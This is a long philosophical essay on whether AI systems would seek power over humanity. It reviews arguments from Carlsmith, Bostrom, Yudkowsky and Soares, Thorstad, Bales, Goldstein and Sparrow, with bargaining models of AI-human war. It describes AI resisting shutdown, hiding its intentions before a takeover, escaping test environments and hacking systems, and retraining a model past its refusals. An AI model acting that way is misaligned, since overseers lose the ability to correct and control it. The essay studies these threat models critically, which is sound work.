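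Levinstein and Rushing call power of the kind Carlsmith defines "goal agnostic". An agent has it if an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal would judge it well placed to achieve a wide range of goals. The presidency of the United States gives surprisingly little of this power. It would help somebody who wanted to cut carbon emissions, but not somebody who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid reporters. Levinstein and Rushing think most people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would avoid becoming president. Carlsmith similarly says that few people try to found a billion-dollar company but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Money seems useful for more goals than command over people is.

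People can switch an AI system off, which would give it a reason to want power over them that a baseball player lacks. If it kept running despite its operators' efforts to stop it, it would have power over them in Weber's sense, though only in that matter. Levinstein and Rushing agree that a system might turn to more aggressive measures if it saw humans as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a material that people also need. But they add that it might prefer to keep people around as trading partners, especially if it had no body.

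The claim that AI systems would seek power over people is therefore a bridging premise. Carlsmith gives some evidence for it, which is strongest for narrow kinds of power, such as the ability to prevent a shutdown, and much weaker for control over humanity as a whole.

### Bostrom's superpowers

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to make the argument famous, instead describes a machine's abilities task by task. Bostrom wrote that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could actually do. He therefore listed six tasks that would matter in a struggle for control: intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system that excels sufficiently at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

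In Bostrom's scenario, an AI that is good at improving itself uses this skill to acquire the other five. It hides its intentions while it prepares and acts openly once nobody can stop it. By then it has a "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom defines as an advantage large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.

The last step is true by definition, since a system with a decisive strategic advantage can dominate the world whatever the advantage consists of. Some of the superpowers, as described, also come close to social power. A system that can reliably manipulate governments resembles the chess club's complete player, who is good at everything that wins offices. But Bostrom gives an argument for the step from superpowers to a decisive advantage. He thinks it depends on the speed of progress, because a project that goes from roughly human ability to vastly greater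 ability within days would leave its rivals no time to catch up. With slower progress, several projects could reach similar levels together, and none might dominate. Carlsmith likewise says that a system's success depends on the constraints it faces as well as on its own capability, and he expects the defenders to have AI systems too.

Bostrom also asked whether the holder of such an advantage would use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it may have been able to dominate the world by threatening to use them. It did not, and the Soviet Union then tested its own bomb. Bostrom thought that an AI might be less restrained, because it would not necessarily share political leaders' aversion to risk or have to persuade thousands of officials and soldiers to go along. This is a real difference for an AI that no longer depends on human staff, but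 one that still does would face much the same problem as a government.

Carlsmith's argument assumes less than Bostrom's, since it doesn't require rapid progress, a single dominant system, or a system that beats humans at every strategically important task. This makes its early premises easier to accept but the disempowerment premise harder to establish, because a system with only some of Bostrom's six superpowers may face opponents who are better at the rest.

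### Yudkowsky, Soares and the other species

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present the most confident version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and to steer it towards chosen outcomes. They argue that developers do not know how to give a superhuman AI the goals they intend, and that humanity would lose a conflict with an AI that had other goals.

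"Steering the world", in their definition, could mean choosing good actions from a given position or actually determining what happens. In the first sense, a prisoner may steer better than the prison governor despite having less power. In the second, a superhuman steerer has social power by definition, so the definition already assumes part of the argument's conclusion, and the open question is whether anybody will build such a steerer.

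Besides defining their terms, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superhuman AI to a game against a strong chess engine, where a spectator can't predict the engine's moves but can predict that it will win. They also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have foreseen what Spanish guns would do. Finally, they tell a detailed story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developers' control and eventually causes human extinction.

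The chess comparison is a good answer to the common objection that nobody can say exactly how an AI would win, because the people who raise it couldn't say exactly how a chess engine would win either. But both sides in chess start with equal forces, so a game shows the effect of skill alone. A world champion can beat a beginner without her queen, but not with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. To apply the comparison to an AI, we need to know how much access, money and human trust it would start with. The Sable story gives one possible answer, which shows that an AI could conceivably get from skill to control but not how likely that is.

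All of these draw on the analogy with humans' control over other species, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the gorilla problem. The analogy provides evidence for a bridging premise because greater cognitive ability really did lead to human control on a very large scale, without the gorillas' consent.

The evidence is hard to interpret, though, because much of people's control comes from technology and knowledge built up over generations, along with trade and large organisations. Carlsmith notes that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Anatomically modern humans lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, without anything like their present control over other animals. Carlsmith replies that AI agents could also form groups and use technology, perhaps better than humans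 can. They would also need less time, since developers train them on much of what humans have written.

Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people choose how to build AI systems and what access to give them. Carlsmith considers this the more important difference. Humans never relied on chimpanzees for food or shelter, but an AI system relies on people to generate its electricity and repair its computers. In Emerson's terms, this dependence gives people power over the system. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that a system's need for electricity and the internet could make a takeover much harder. People's advantage would shrink if machines ran the power stations and did the repairs, and it would pass to the AI if people could no longer live without it.

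Yudkowsky and Soares link intelligence to social power partly by definition and partly by analogy. The analogy makes it reasonable to worry about building something more intelligent than us, but it can't support the near-certainty in their title, because the case it relies on differs from ours in who controlled the process and who depended on whom.

### How easy a takeover would have to be

In a later post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith found that these older arguments rely heavily on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over the world very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different methods. He calls this an extremely intense level of capability, and suspects that much of the public's scepticism comes from doubting this assumption.

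The ease of a takeover affects both what a rational system would choose and whether it would succeed. Carlsmith compares the system's favourite takeover plan with its best peaceful alternative. The comparison depends on how good the alternative is, how much the system would gain from success, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, and how much the system dislikes what it would have to do along the way.

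Suppose a system values its best peaceful option at 80, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. (These numbers are illustrative and not Carlsmith's.) A takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. If success is worth just 81, because the system already gets nearly everything it wants, the chance has to be above 80/81, or about 98.8 per cent. If the system also dislikes lying to people enough to take 2 points off the value of success, it won't attempt a takeover that requires lying, even if it is certain to succeed.

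This explains Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The extra certainty is worth almost nothing, so the plan makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over. Carlsmith calls the example silly but instructive. He compares the AI to somebody who wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with her family. If ruling the world requires a month of hacking and construction away from home, she will stay with her family and accept a tiny doubt about the paperclip.

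Defenders of the older arguments reply to the point about lying that a system with many ways to take over will probably find one that its scruples allow, such as misleading everybody with a statement that does not count as a lie by its own internal standard. This reply again assumes that takeover is easy, since a scruple may block every route if only one or two exist.

Great social power is therefore a premise of these arguments, and the power-seeking follows from it. If that premise is weakened, both the AI's chance of success and its motive to try become doubtful.

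### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad objects to the motive directly. He starts from Bostrom's original statement of instrumental convergence, which says that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad thinks this runs together claims of very different strength, and he distinguishes three:

- Goal realization: certain things would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
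- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

That something would be useful to an agent (goal realization) doesn't mean the agent will pursue it (goal pursuit), because an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The step to catastrophic goal pursuit is larger still. Nearly everyone wants a salary, but few people rob banks, and hardly anybody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad adds that most people find the idea of ruling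 the world unappealing, regardless of whether they could do it.

Only catastrophic goal pursuit would support Carlsmith's later premises, and Thorstad examines two arguments for expecting it. One appeals to misalignment. He accepts that developers will build systems whose goals are slightly wrong, but catastrophic goal pursuit would require systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighs the harm. Russell imagines an AI that looks for a cure for cancer as fast as possible, and gives every living person tumours so that it can run its trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and had that sole aim. It refused, and gave the right moral reasons. He concludes that systems that understand so well what people mean are much less likely to pursue a badly worded goal at all costs.

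This is the weakest part of his case. A system can know what people want without wanting it too, and Carlsmith expects a sophisticated system to understand which behaviour its testers are looking for whether or not it shares their goals. A model's answer to a question is also poor evidence of what it will do with tools. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. These incidents fall far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, so they don't establish that AI systems would pursue goals to the point of catastrophe, but they do make it harder to rely on moral understanding as a safeguard.

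The other argument appeals to theorems such as Turner and colleagues'. Thorstad replies that POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales also has reason to seek POWER. To show that the agent would disempower people, we need to know what its goals are and what would satisfy them, knowledge the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

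He also thinks the theorems bear on the wrong step. They suggest that agents will avoid being shut down. This would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would start trying.

### Dreamland

In his argument about the method of counting options, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any of these states to any other in one step, but it can never leave the network. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

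If we make Dreamland large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions should favour going there. Suppose the outside world consists of three rooms and Dreamland of nine states, with independent random rewards for all twelve. A patient agent will enter Dreamland whenever the highest reward lies there, which happens in nine cases out of twelve. We could therefore make the agent harmless 75 per cent of the time by adding states to Dreamland.

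Defenders can accept this result or reject it, and Thorstad thinks either choice creates a problem for them. If they accept it, they have found an easy way to remove the danger. If they reject it on the grounds that a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and care about none of them, they are relying on what the agent wants rather than on the number of states. They then can't infer that agents will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is one state among many.

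I think most readers would agree that a defender should reject it and give a narrower argument. People want AI systems to achieve things in the outside world, such as running a company or completing an experiment. A system with such goals gains nothing from Dreamland or shutdown, however many states they contain. This is a plausible reason to expect resistance to shutdown, but it depends on an assumption about what developers will build, and the theorem adds little to it.

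Thorstad also illustrates why the values that "most" reward functions contain need not be the likely ones. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a robber's values, and if blackmail and murder are added to the list, many more rearrangements favour a crime. But he is no more likely to have become a criminal because the list is longer, since his upbringing did not pick his values at random. Carlsmith accepts a version of this point about AI in his post, using an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts do not form a working car, but this is no reason to expect that a car from a factory won't start. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether developers can select an AI's goals as reliably as a factory assembles cars.

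### Gallow's result and the defenders' replies

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a related conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he used decision theory to ask what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He found that rationality alone inclines such agents towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. But he found no similar tendency towards acquiring resources or improving themselves, which are also on Bostrom's list, and concluded that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

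According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that a preference for more choices later need not be a preference for power over people, because disempowering humans might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Thorstad concludes more generally that deriving dangerous power-seeking requires more than minimal assumptions about an agent's nature and motives.

Bales and colleagues reply that this lesson applies to critics as well. Gallow's negative results depend on the assumption that desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and the goals of real systems will not be. Developers may train systems to make money or win contests, for which resources are obviously useful, and somebody might even deliberately give a system the goal of gaining power. We therefore can't rely on results about random desires for reassurance about such systems.

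Carlsmith also has a reply to Thorstad's bank example. Most people have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours, and face laws and police, so seeking great power is rarely worth it. Their modest behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how they, or an AI, would behave if power were easy to get. He thinks some training might produce a system that pursues a bad goal but never considers seizing power for it. He calls this "a delicate dance", because the system would have to understand that power would help and yet consistently ignore this. Thorstad could answer that the system need not ignore anything if it also cares about people, as he does when he walks past the bank. The disagreement would then be about how well training can instil that care, which neither the definition of power nor any theorem about it can settle.

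The number of agents that have to behave badly also matters. Thorstad's strongest claim is about "a wide range of intelligent agents", while Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only some of the systems in use to behave badly. If developers release hundreds of different models, a few with extreme goals would satisfy that premise. But those few would satisfy the disempowerment premise only if they could defeat everybody else, including the AI systems working for their opponents.

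Perhaps the best reply is that catastrophe might not require any agent to seek control over humanity. In his disempowerment premise, Carlsmith adds together the power-seeking of many systems, each of which might seek only a little more power than people meant it to have. He points out that chimpanzees have lost control of their future even though no single person or government rules the world. Many of the farmers and loggers who cleared their forests only wanted an income. Carlsmith thinks humanity would be in a similarly weak position if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and also controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. But systems that control most economic growth already have a great deal of social power, and a defender of the argument has to explain how they would get it.

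## From the power to act to power over people

If AI systems come to control much of the economy, it is a separate question whether people would have less power as a result. Bales thinks writers on takeover have neglected this question. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power and that their goals won't include respect for human flourishing, then asks what would follow for people.

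A simple argument makes the answer look obvious:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore people will lose power.

Bales rejects this argument because it equivocates between two kinds of power, so the conclusion does not follow. The first premise sounds right for power-over, since nobody can rule without subjects, but it is false for power-to. If a researcher discovers a cure for cancer, the money she earns lets her do more than before, and the patients who recover can do more too. The second premise is about power-to, since it rests on instrumental convergence and on Carlsmith's definition of power.

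Even for power-over, the first premise is too broad. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach from the philosopher Amy Allen. The coach decides how the players train and who plays in which position, but with their consent and to improve their skills and careers. She has power over them without disempowering them. Bales concludes that power-over disempowers people only when it is illegitimate, and he calls illegitimate power-over domination. So the first premise holds only for domination, and anyone who uses it must first show that AI systems will dominate people, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

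### Three ways to lose power

Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment:

- Domination means that somebody else has illegitimate power over people. Bales doesn't settle what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder can use it against the interests of the people under it.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a decent life, for instance because they can no longer get food and shelter or form friendships.
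- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. A human dictator would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still be making the decisions.

Domination and material harm can occur separately. A rich town under a foreign governor may live well despite being dominated. The owners of a factory that drains a river can ruin the farmers downstream without giving them any orders.

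Disenfranchisement would also make extinction more likely, since people who want humanity to survive currently make many important decisions. In a milder scenario, people could still make the decisions while AI systems shape what they believe and want, as in Lukes's third face of power. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

### Power over people as a means

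One way to repair the argument is to claim that AI systems will seek power over people as a means to the power to act. Bales gives two reasons why they might. A system that controlled people could put them to work on its own goals. It could also protect itself by stopping them from switching it off or building a rival.

Whether this would be domination depends partly on what makes power legitimate. On one view that Allen discusses, power over somebody is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit. An AI system pursuing its own goals would then dominate the people it hired, even if it paid them excellent wages. On another view, power over somebody is not domination if that person in fact benefits. Bales prefers the stricter view, but it seems to imply, awkwardly, that many ordinary employers dominate their staff, because they hire people for their own profit.

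The argument for incapacitation and disenfranchisement also assumes that some AI systems will have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large parts of the world. For example, a trading system might aim to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A system with a narrowly scoped goal might only have to advise, within the next minute, on whether to buy a particular share. The system with the broad goal has a reason to get as much work out of people as it can and to prevent even minor interference. A system with a more modest goal might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do, and would gain little from steering civilization.

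There is an exception if seizing control is very easy. Several systems with modest goals might then sign a binding contract to take over together and serve all their goals. Bales replies that this requires strong assumptions about the systems' power and their ability to coordinate. He considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broadly scoped goals.

The argument also works only if the systems are neither too weak nor too capable. A weak system could not gain power over people, and a very capable one would have little reason to control them, because it could do all the work better itself and would have nothing to fear from them. Bales calls the range between these extremes the Goldilocks zone. The zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity may already be too capable to need human labour or fear human anger. If it does exist and capabilities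 grow fairly smoothly, AI systems should pass through it at some point.

Bales mentions in a footnote that a system might be good at seizing power but weak in other ways. This seems at least as likely as the other profiles, since a program that can break into a bank's computers may still need people to do electrical work. A system too strong for the zone wouldn't necessarily be safe either, because having no use for people would remove its reason to control them but also one reason to spare them.

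### Trade or force

Even a system in the Goldilocks zone might prefer to pay people. Bales points out that countries sometimes fight for the products of each other's labour and sometimes buy them. War is expensive even for the winner, and an AI system that used force would risk retaliation. People might try to shut it down with the help of the AI systems they still controlled, or ally with some independent systems against others. The argument for domination is therefore most straightforward if the system would gain more by force than by trade, and Bales thinks this is far from inevitable.

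He also cites research by the economists Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make it more likely, because each country depends less on any one of the others. Bales infers that trade might keep the peace best if there were only one advanced AI system. But people can play AI systems off against one another only if there are several, so we probably can't rely fully on both safeguards at once.

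Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, studies the same choice with the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in international relations. AI and humanity dispute a stock of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a proportion d of the resources and the winner takes the rest. If the AI side's chance of winning is p, its expected gain from war is p(1 − d), and humanity's is (1 − p)(1 − d).

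Suppose p is 0.3 and d is 0.2. The AI side can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the resources from a war, and humanity can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Any agreement that gives the AI side between 24 and 44 per cent is better for both than fighting. More generally, the two expected gains add up to only 1 − d, so some division is always better for both sides than war.

This seems to favour trade, but Goldstein argues that the conditions for a peaceful bargain are especially likely to be missing between people and AI. The two sides have to agree roughly on each side's chance of winning. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division satisfies both because the total of 1.12 is more than there is to share. Disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of victory, and nobody has fought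 such a war before.

Each side must also be able to trust the other to keep the agreement. Suppose the AI side's chance of winning is 0.3 today, but both sides expect it to rise to 0.8 within ten years. The AI side could then expect to get 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) by fighting, so people could keep at most 36 per cent in any later bargain. If a war today would settle the matter permanently, people might prefer to fight now for an expected 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8). The AI side might foresee this and attack first. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

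Some bargains would shift power. Letting people keep an off switch would weaken the AI side, and letting the AI side improve itself would strengthen it, so there is no obvious compromise. If fighting broke out, it might also be hard to limit. Human enemies can often stop at a border or spare each other's cities, but an AI system may have no territory or civilians, so there may be no similar limits to observe.

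*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an online post about conflicts among AI systems, last edited in July 2026, suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. Such commitments could help with the problem of trust. If a system could also prove to people that it would never demand more than 40 per cent, and they could check the proof, its future growth would be less of a threat to them. But systems that could make binding commitments to one another and not to people might find it easier to form a coalition against people.

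Law could make trade more attractive by more conventional means. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems basic rights in private law, which covers areas such as contracts and property, arguing that trade creates enormous value in the long run, whereas violence destroys it. They describe these rights as "not a panacea" and also consider imposing legal duties on AI systems. Owning property gives a system something to lose only while somebody can take the property away, so this approach works best when neither side can ignore the other. Goldstein similarly limits his model to a broad middle range of capabilities, since a side that is far more powerful has little reason to bargain with the other.

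Peaceful trade can still reduce people's power. Bales mentions critics who regard China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of investment and lending abroad, as a means of gaining power over other countries. An AI supplier that its customers could not replace would have power over them in Emerson's sense, even if it threatened no one. A defender would then have to explain which economic relationships would disempower people, and how badly.

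### Power-to at other people's expense

The other repair doesn't rely on power over people. Power-to does not in general deprive others, but some ways of gaining it do. A company that invents a better way of mining may increase the supply of metal for everyone, but a thief gains only what his victim loses. Honest buyers can also deprive others when there isn't enough of something for everyone.

Using power-to can also harm people. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that anyone who plants trees or poisons forests changes the conditions in which other people have to live. An AI system could incapacitate people in this way, for instance by covering farmland with solar panels, without telling them what to do.

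The argument again depends on AI systems having broadly scoped goals, at least if few of them are outside human control. A system with modest goals needs only modest resources, although a very large number of such systems, which Bales compares to locusts, might together consume too much. A system with an unlimited goal might seek nearly everything, and Yudkowsky pointed out that this could include the atoms in people's bodies. Bales calls this a chilling thought but says it is far from established that AI systems will have such extreme goals.

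There is no upper limit on capability here, because it doesn't matter whether people are useful or dangerous to the system. But the system would have to be capable enough to overcome people, who would fight to keep their food and land.

Disenfranchisement could leave people with too few resources to build a civilization worth having, but it could also happen while they live comfortably. Bales imagines that people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilization of their own. The systems might leave the Earth alone out of slight concern for people, or because people could retaliate with weapons that would survive an attack. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy. Some would deny that this is disempowerment, and Bales leaves the question partly open.

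The table shows what each repair needs in order to reach each form of disempowerment.

| | AI systems seek power over people | AI systems gain or use power-to at people's expense |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | The power must be illegitimate, which is clearest if force pays better than trade | The systems must use their gains to acquire illegitimate power over people |
| Incapacitation | Broadly scoped goals | Scarce resources, and either broadly scoped goals or a very large number of systems |
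| Disenfranchisement | Broadly scoped goals | Broadly scoped goals, though people may keep the Earth |
| Capability required | Enough to control people, but not so much that their labour and resistance no longer matter | Enough to take resources, with no upper limit |

### What the radical outcomes require

Bales ends with ten claims that matter for whether AI systems would radically disempower humanity. Four are about goals: some systems will be goal-driven, some of their goals will be broadly scoped, people won't be able to make those goals safe, and the goals will encourage power-seeking. Three are about success: some systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, goal-driven systems will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily give them a great deal of power. The other three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than cooperation, and that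 AI systems will seek power-to in situations where this deprives others.

Radical disempowerment could happen even if some of these claims were false, and it would not be certain even if they were all true. But the case for it is much stronger if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals. Bales concludes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right in one sense, because the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if their assumptions hold. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled.

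Little of the argument is about skill. Even proof that AI systems will far surpass people at every relevant task would leave most of the ten claims on his list as uncertain as before. The claim that people will hand over power, for example, is about the choices of companies, voters and governments.

### The benevolent master

Bales concentrates on AI systems that use illegitimate power. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that it is bad enough for AI systems to be able to use such power, even if they never do. He starts from a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers have since asked how to ensure that a superintelligent AI is friendly. Sparrow replies that even if it treated us kindly, we would still be its pets.

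He relies on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that understands freedom as having no master. In Philip Pettit's 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the party can interfere as it pleases, without having to consider the interests and opinions of those affected.

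Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains the idea with a metaphor from Isaiah Berlin, who thought that people choose freely if every door in front of them is open. Pettit adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could close one. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes still depends on the master's continuing goodwill, as does a worker whose employer can dismiss her at any time for any reason.

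Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for our own good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Having the AI ask people what they want and then carry it out is a better suggestion, but for Sparrow, power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Citizens must be able to stop a government that listens to them but fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence.

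Even a guarantee that the AI will never want to harm us would not be enough, because it still could if it wanted to. Sparrow says that the AI would have to be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that we could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with that limit would really be an agent. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

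Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most decent people cannot want to torture a child for fun, yet are still agents. But his main objection is that the argument would apply equally to God. A perfectly good God could also interfere in our choices, and we could not overthrow him either. Anyone who would be glad if God existed must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a corrupt future humanity about to destroy every other civilization in the galaxy, and argues that a friendly AI that could stop humanity would be better than one that had to obey it. He adds that parents dominate their children, often rightly.

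This is an argument that domination might be worth accepting, not that it would be absent. The comparison with parents is also incomplete, because courts can remove children from abusive parents, and children grow up. People living under Luck's AI would have no court to turn to if they thought it had judged wrongly.

### Whether capability is enough

Sparrow makes a good case that great power over people is dangerous to freedom even when its holder is benevolent. He gives much less support for the earlier step from intelligence to power. He calls it "an article of faith" among writers on superintelligence that such a system could defeat human attempts to limit its power, and he assumes for the sake of argument that they are right. His argument depends on this assumption, which nothing in republican philosophy supports.

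Without that premise, skill alone does not amount to domination. In Pettit's more recent wording, the dominating party must be able to interfere "with little or no difficulty or danger". A heavyweight boxer could easily break his neighbour's arm, but he would probably go to prison for it, so he can't use his strength as he pleases. Similarly, an offline model doesn't dominate the engineer who can unplug it, though an identical copy running a power grid may dominate a whole city. When Bales accepts that AI systems could dominate people without interfering, he assumes that they already control crucial military and economic systems and have used that control to gain wealth and political power.

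Power over people doesn't require great skill either. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already threaten republican freedom, because they can influence what people think and do without their noticing, while users have little power over them. These algorithms are nowhere near superintelligent, but they have influence because they determine what billions of people see. Pettit holds that only an agent, such as a person or a company, can dominate, so by his definition the one dominating users is probably the company that runs the algorithm.

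### Whether institutions could remove the domination

Republicans have never thought that freedom requires equal abilities. Under Pettit's eyeball test, people are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Laws and social norms make this possible by protecting everybody's basic liberties, and the test allows large differences in wealth and influence. Sparrow argues that people would fail the test with a superintelligence because they would not be its equals. But the boxer's neighbour can look him in the eye without being his equal in strength. The test requires equal status, which institutions can sometimes provide.

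Institutions can free the neighbour from domination because the police are stronger than the boxer. Sparrow could reply that no police force would be stronger than a superintelligence. If it obeyed the law only because it chose to, it would be like an emperor who respects a constitution that he could abolish at any time. Institutions can therefore remove the AI's domination only while they can enforce their rules against it, for instance because it depends on people for electricity and repairs.

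Other AI systems might do the enforcing. Bales suggests in a footnote that a group of systems could set up institutions to prevent its members from exercising power over people, or to ensure that they exercise it legitimately. This would stop any single system from interfering at will, but the group still could, so people would need some way to challenge its decisions. Goldstein proposes letting AI systems take part in democratic politics to reduce the risk of war. That would give people and AI systems a peaceful way to settle disputes, but if every copy of a model had a vote, people might soon become a permanent minority.

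Human societies face a version of the same problem. Citizens who are strong enough together to restrain their government are also strong enough to overpower any individual among them. If the mere possibility of such an alliance counted as domination, nobody could be free. Pettit's condition about difficulty and danger suggests a solution, because it is hard to unite millions of people with different interests against one person. Uniting thousands of copies of the same model might be much easier, so people would probably be safer under institutions made up of many different AI systems, built by rival developers for different purposes.

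## How an AI system could gain power over people, and what stands in its way

Sparrow assumed that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. This is a causal claim, like the claim that a good education leads to a high income. To test it, we have to ask how superintelligence would lead to that result, what other conditions are needed, and what could prevent it. We also have to say which result we mean, because killing people, ruling them and permanently determining their future have different requirements.

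### Destroying, ruling and locking in

To kill a great many people, an attacker needs a destructive means and a way to use it. The victims don't have to obey him or even know who he is. A ruler also needs guards and officials who keep working for him, and most other people have to comply most of the time, for years. Locking in a political order, or making it permanent, requires institutions (or machines that do their work) that can outlast everyone who might resist. A dictator who rules for forty years hasn't locked in his order if the regime collapses after he dies.

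Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the possible outcomes slightly differently, into human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment, and insist that each needs its own argument. Because people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors. An argument for permanent disempowerment has to include a reason why people would never regain their influence, and even a century without recovery would not prove that they never will.

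Sceptics can overlook these differences too. A sceptic might argue that AI systems have no authority over anyone, so they have no power, and so they cannot cause a catastrophe. This argument equivocates, using "power" to mean authority at one step and the ability to do damage at the next. Something with no authority can still cause a catastrophe, as viruses have by killing millions of people.

In a talk on why experts disagree about existential risk from AI, the physicist Michael Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to gain political power in 1990 and failed. Its leaders then turned from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, though the cult's attacks killed only dozens. The cult got further with chemistry than with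 politics, which depends on other people's votes. But it still needed cooperation from its members, some of whom were trained scientists, and it had enough money to buy a sheep station in Australia, where it looked for uranium. An AI system without authority over the public would need some substitute for this cooperation and money.

### Nielsen's recipe for ruin

Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power that a superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines wield it, rather than a machine takeover in particular. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everybody. Bostrom calls the idea that such technologies exist the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would speed up science enough to find one, and would put it within reach of people who today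 lack the expertise and the money.

One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them, and many researchers who had been working towards them have publicly stopped.

Nielsen observes that many people dismiss existential risk from AI altogether because they find it hard to believe that a technology could escape human control. He is right that their conclusion doesn't follow. But his own argument also depends on further premises, namely that a recipe for catastrophe exists, that somebody willing to use it gets the necessary help and materials, and that society's defences fail.

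The premise about help is fairly strong. Developers train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to help much more with dangerous biology. The premise about materials is weaker. Nielsen cites the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor, who believed that a very simple bomb was possible. But Nielsen concedes that the difficulty of getting fissile material may be why nobody seems to have built one.

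Nielsen says the best objection to his scenario is that society can defend itself. Governments can control laboratory equipment and screen orders for genetic material, and AI will help them do it. He expects these defences to work in the short term, but not if capabilities jump. To show that experts can miss a jump, he cites Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The anecdote shows that an expert can be badly wrong about a weapon, but it is weak evidence about how fast institutions adapt.

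Nielsen also defines superintelligence as including the ability to act in the physical world. Applying his conclusion to a system defined only by its reasoning ability requires the additional assumption that the system can act in the world.

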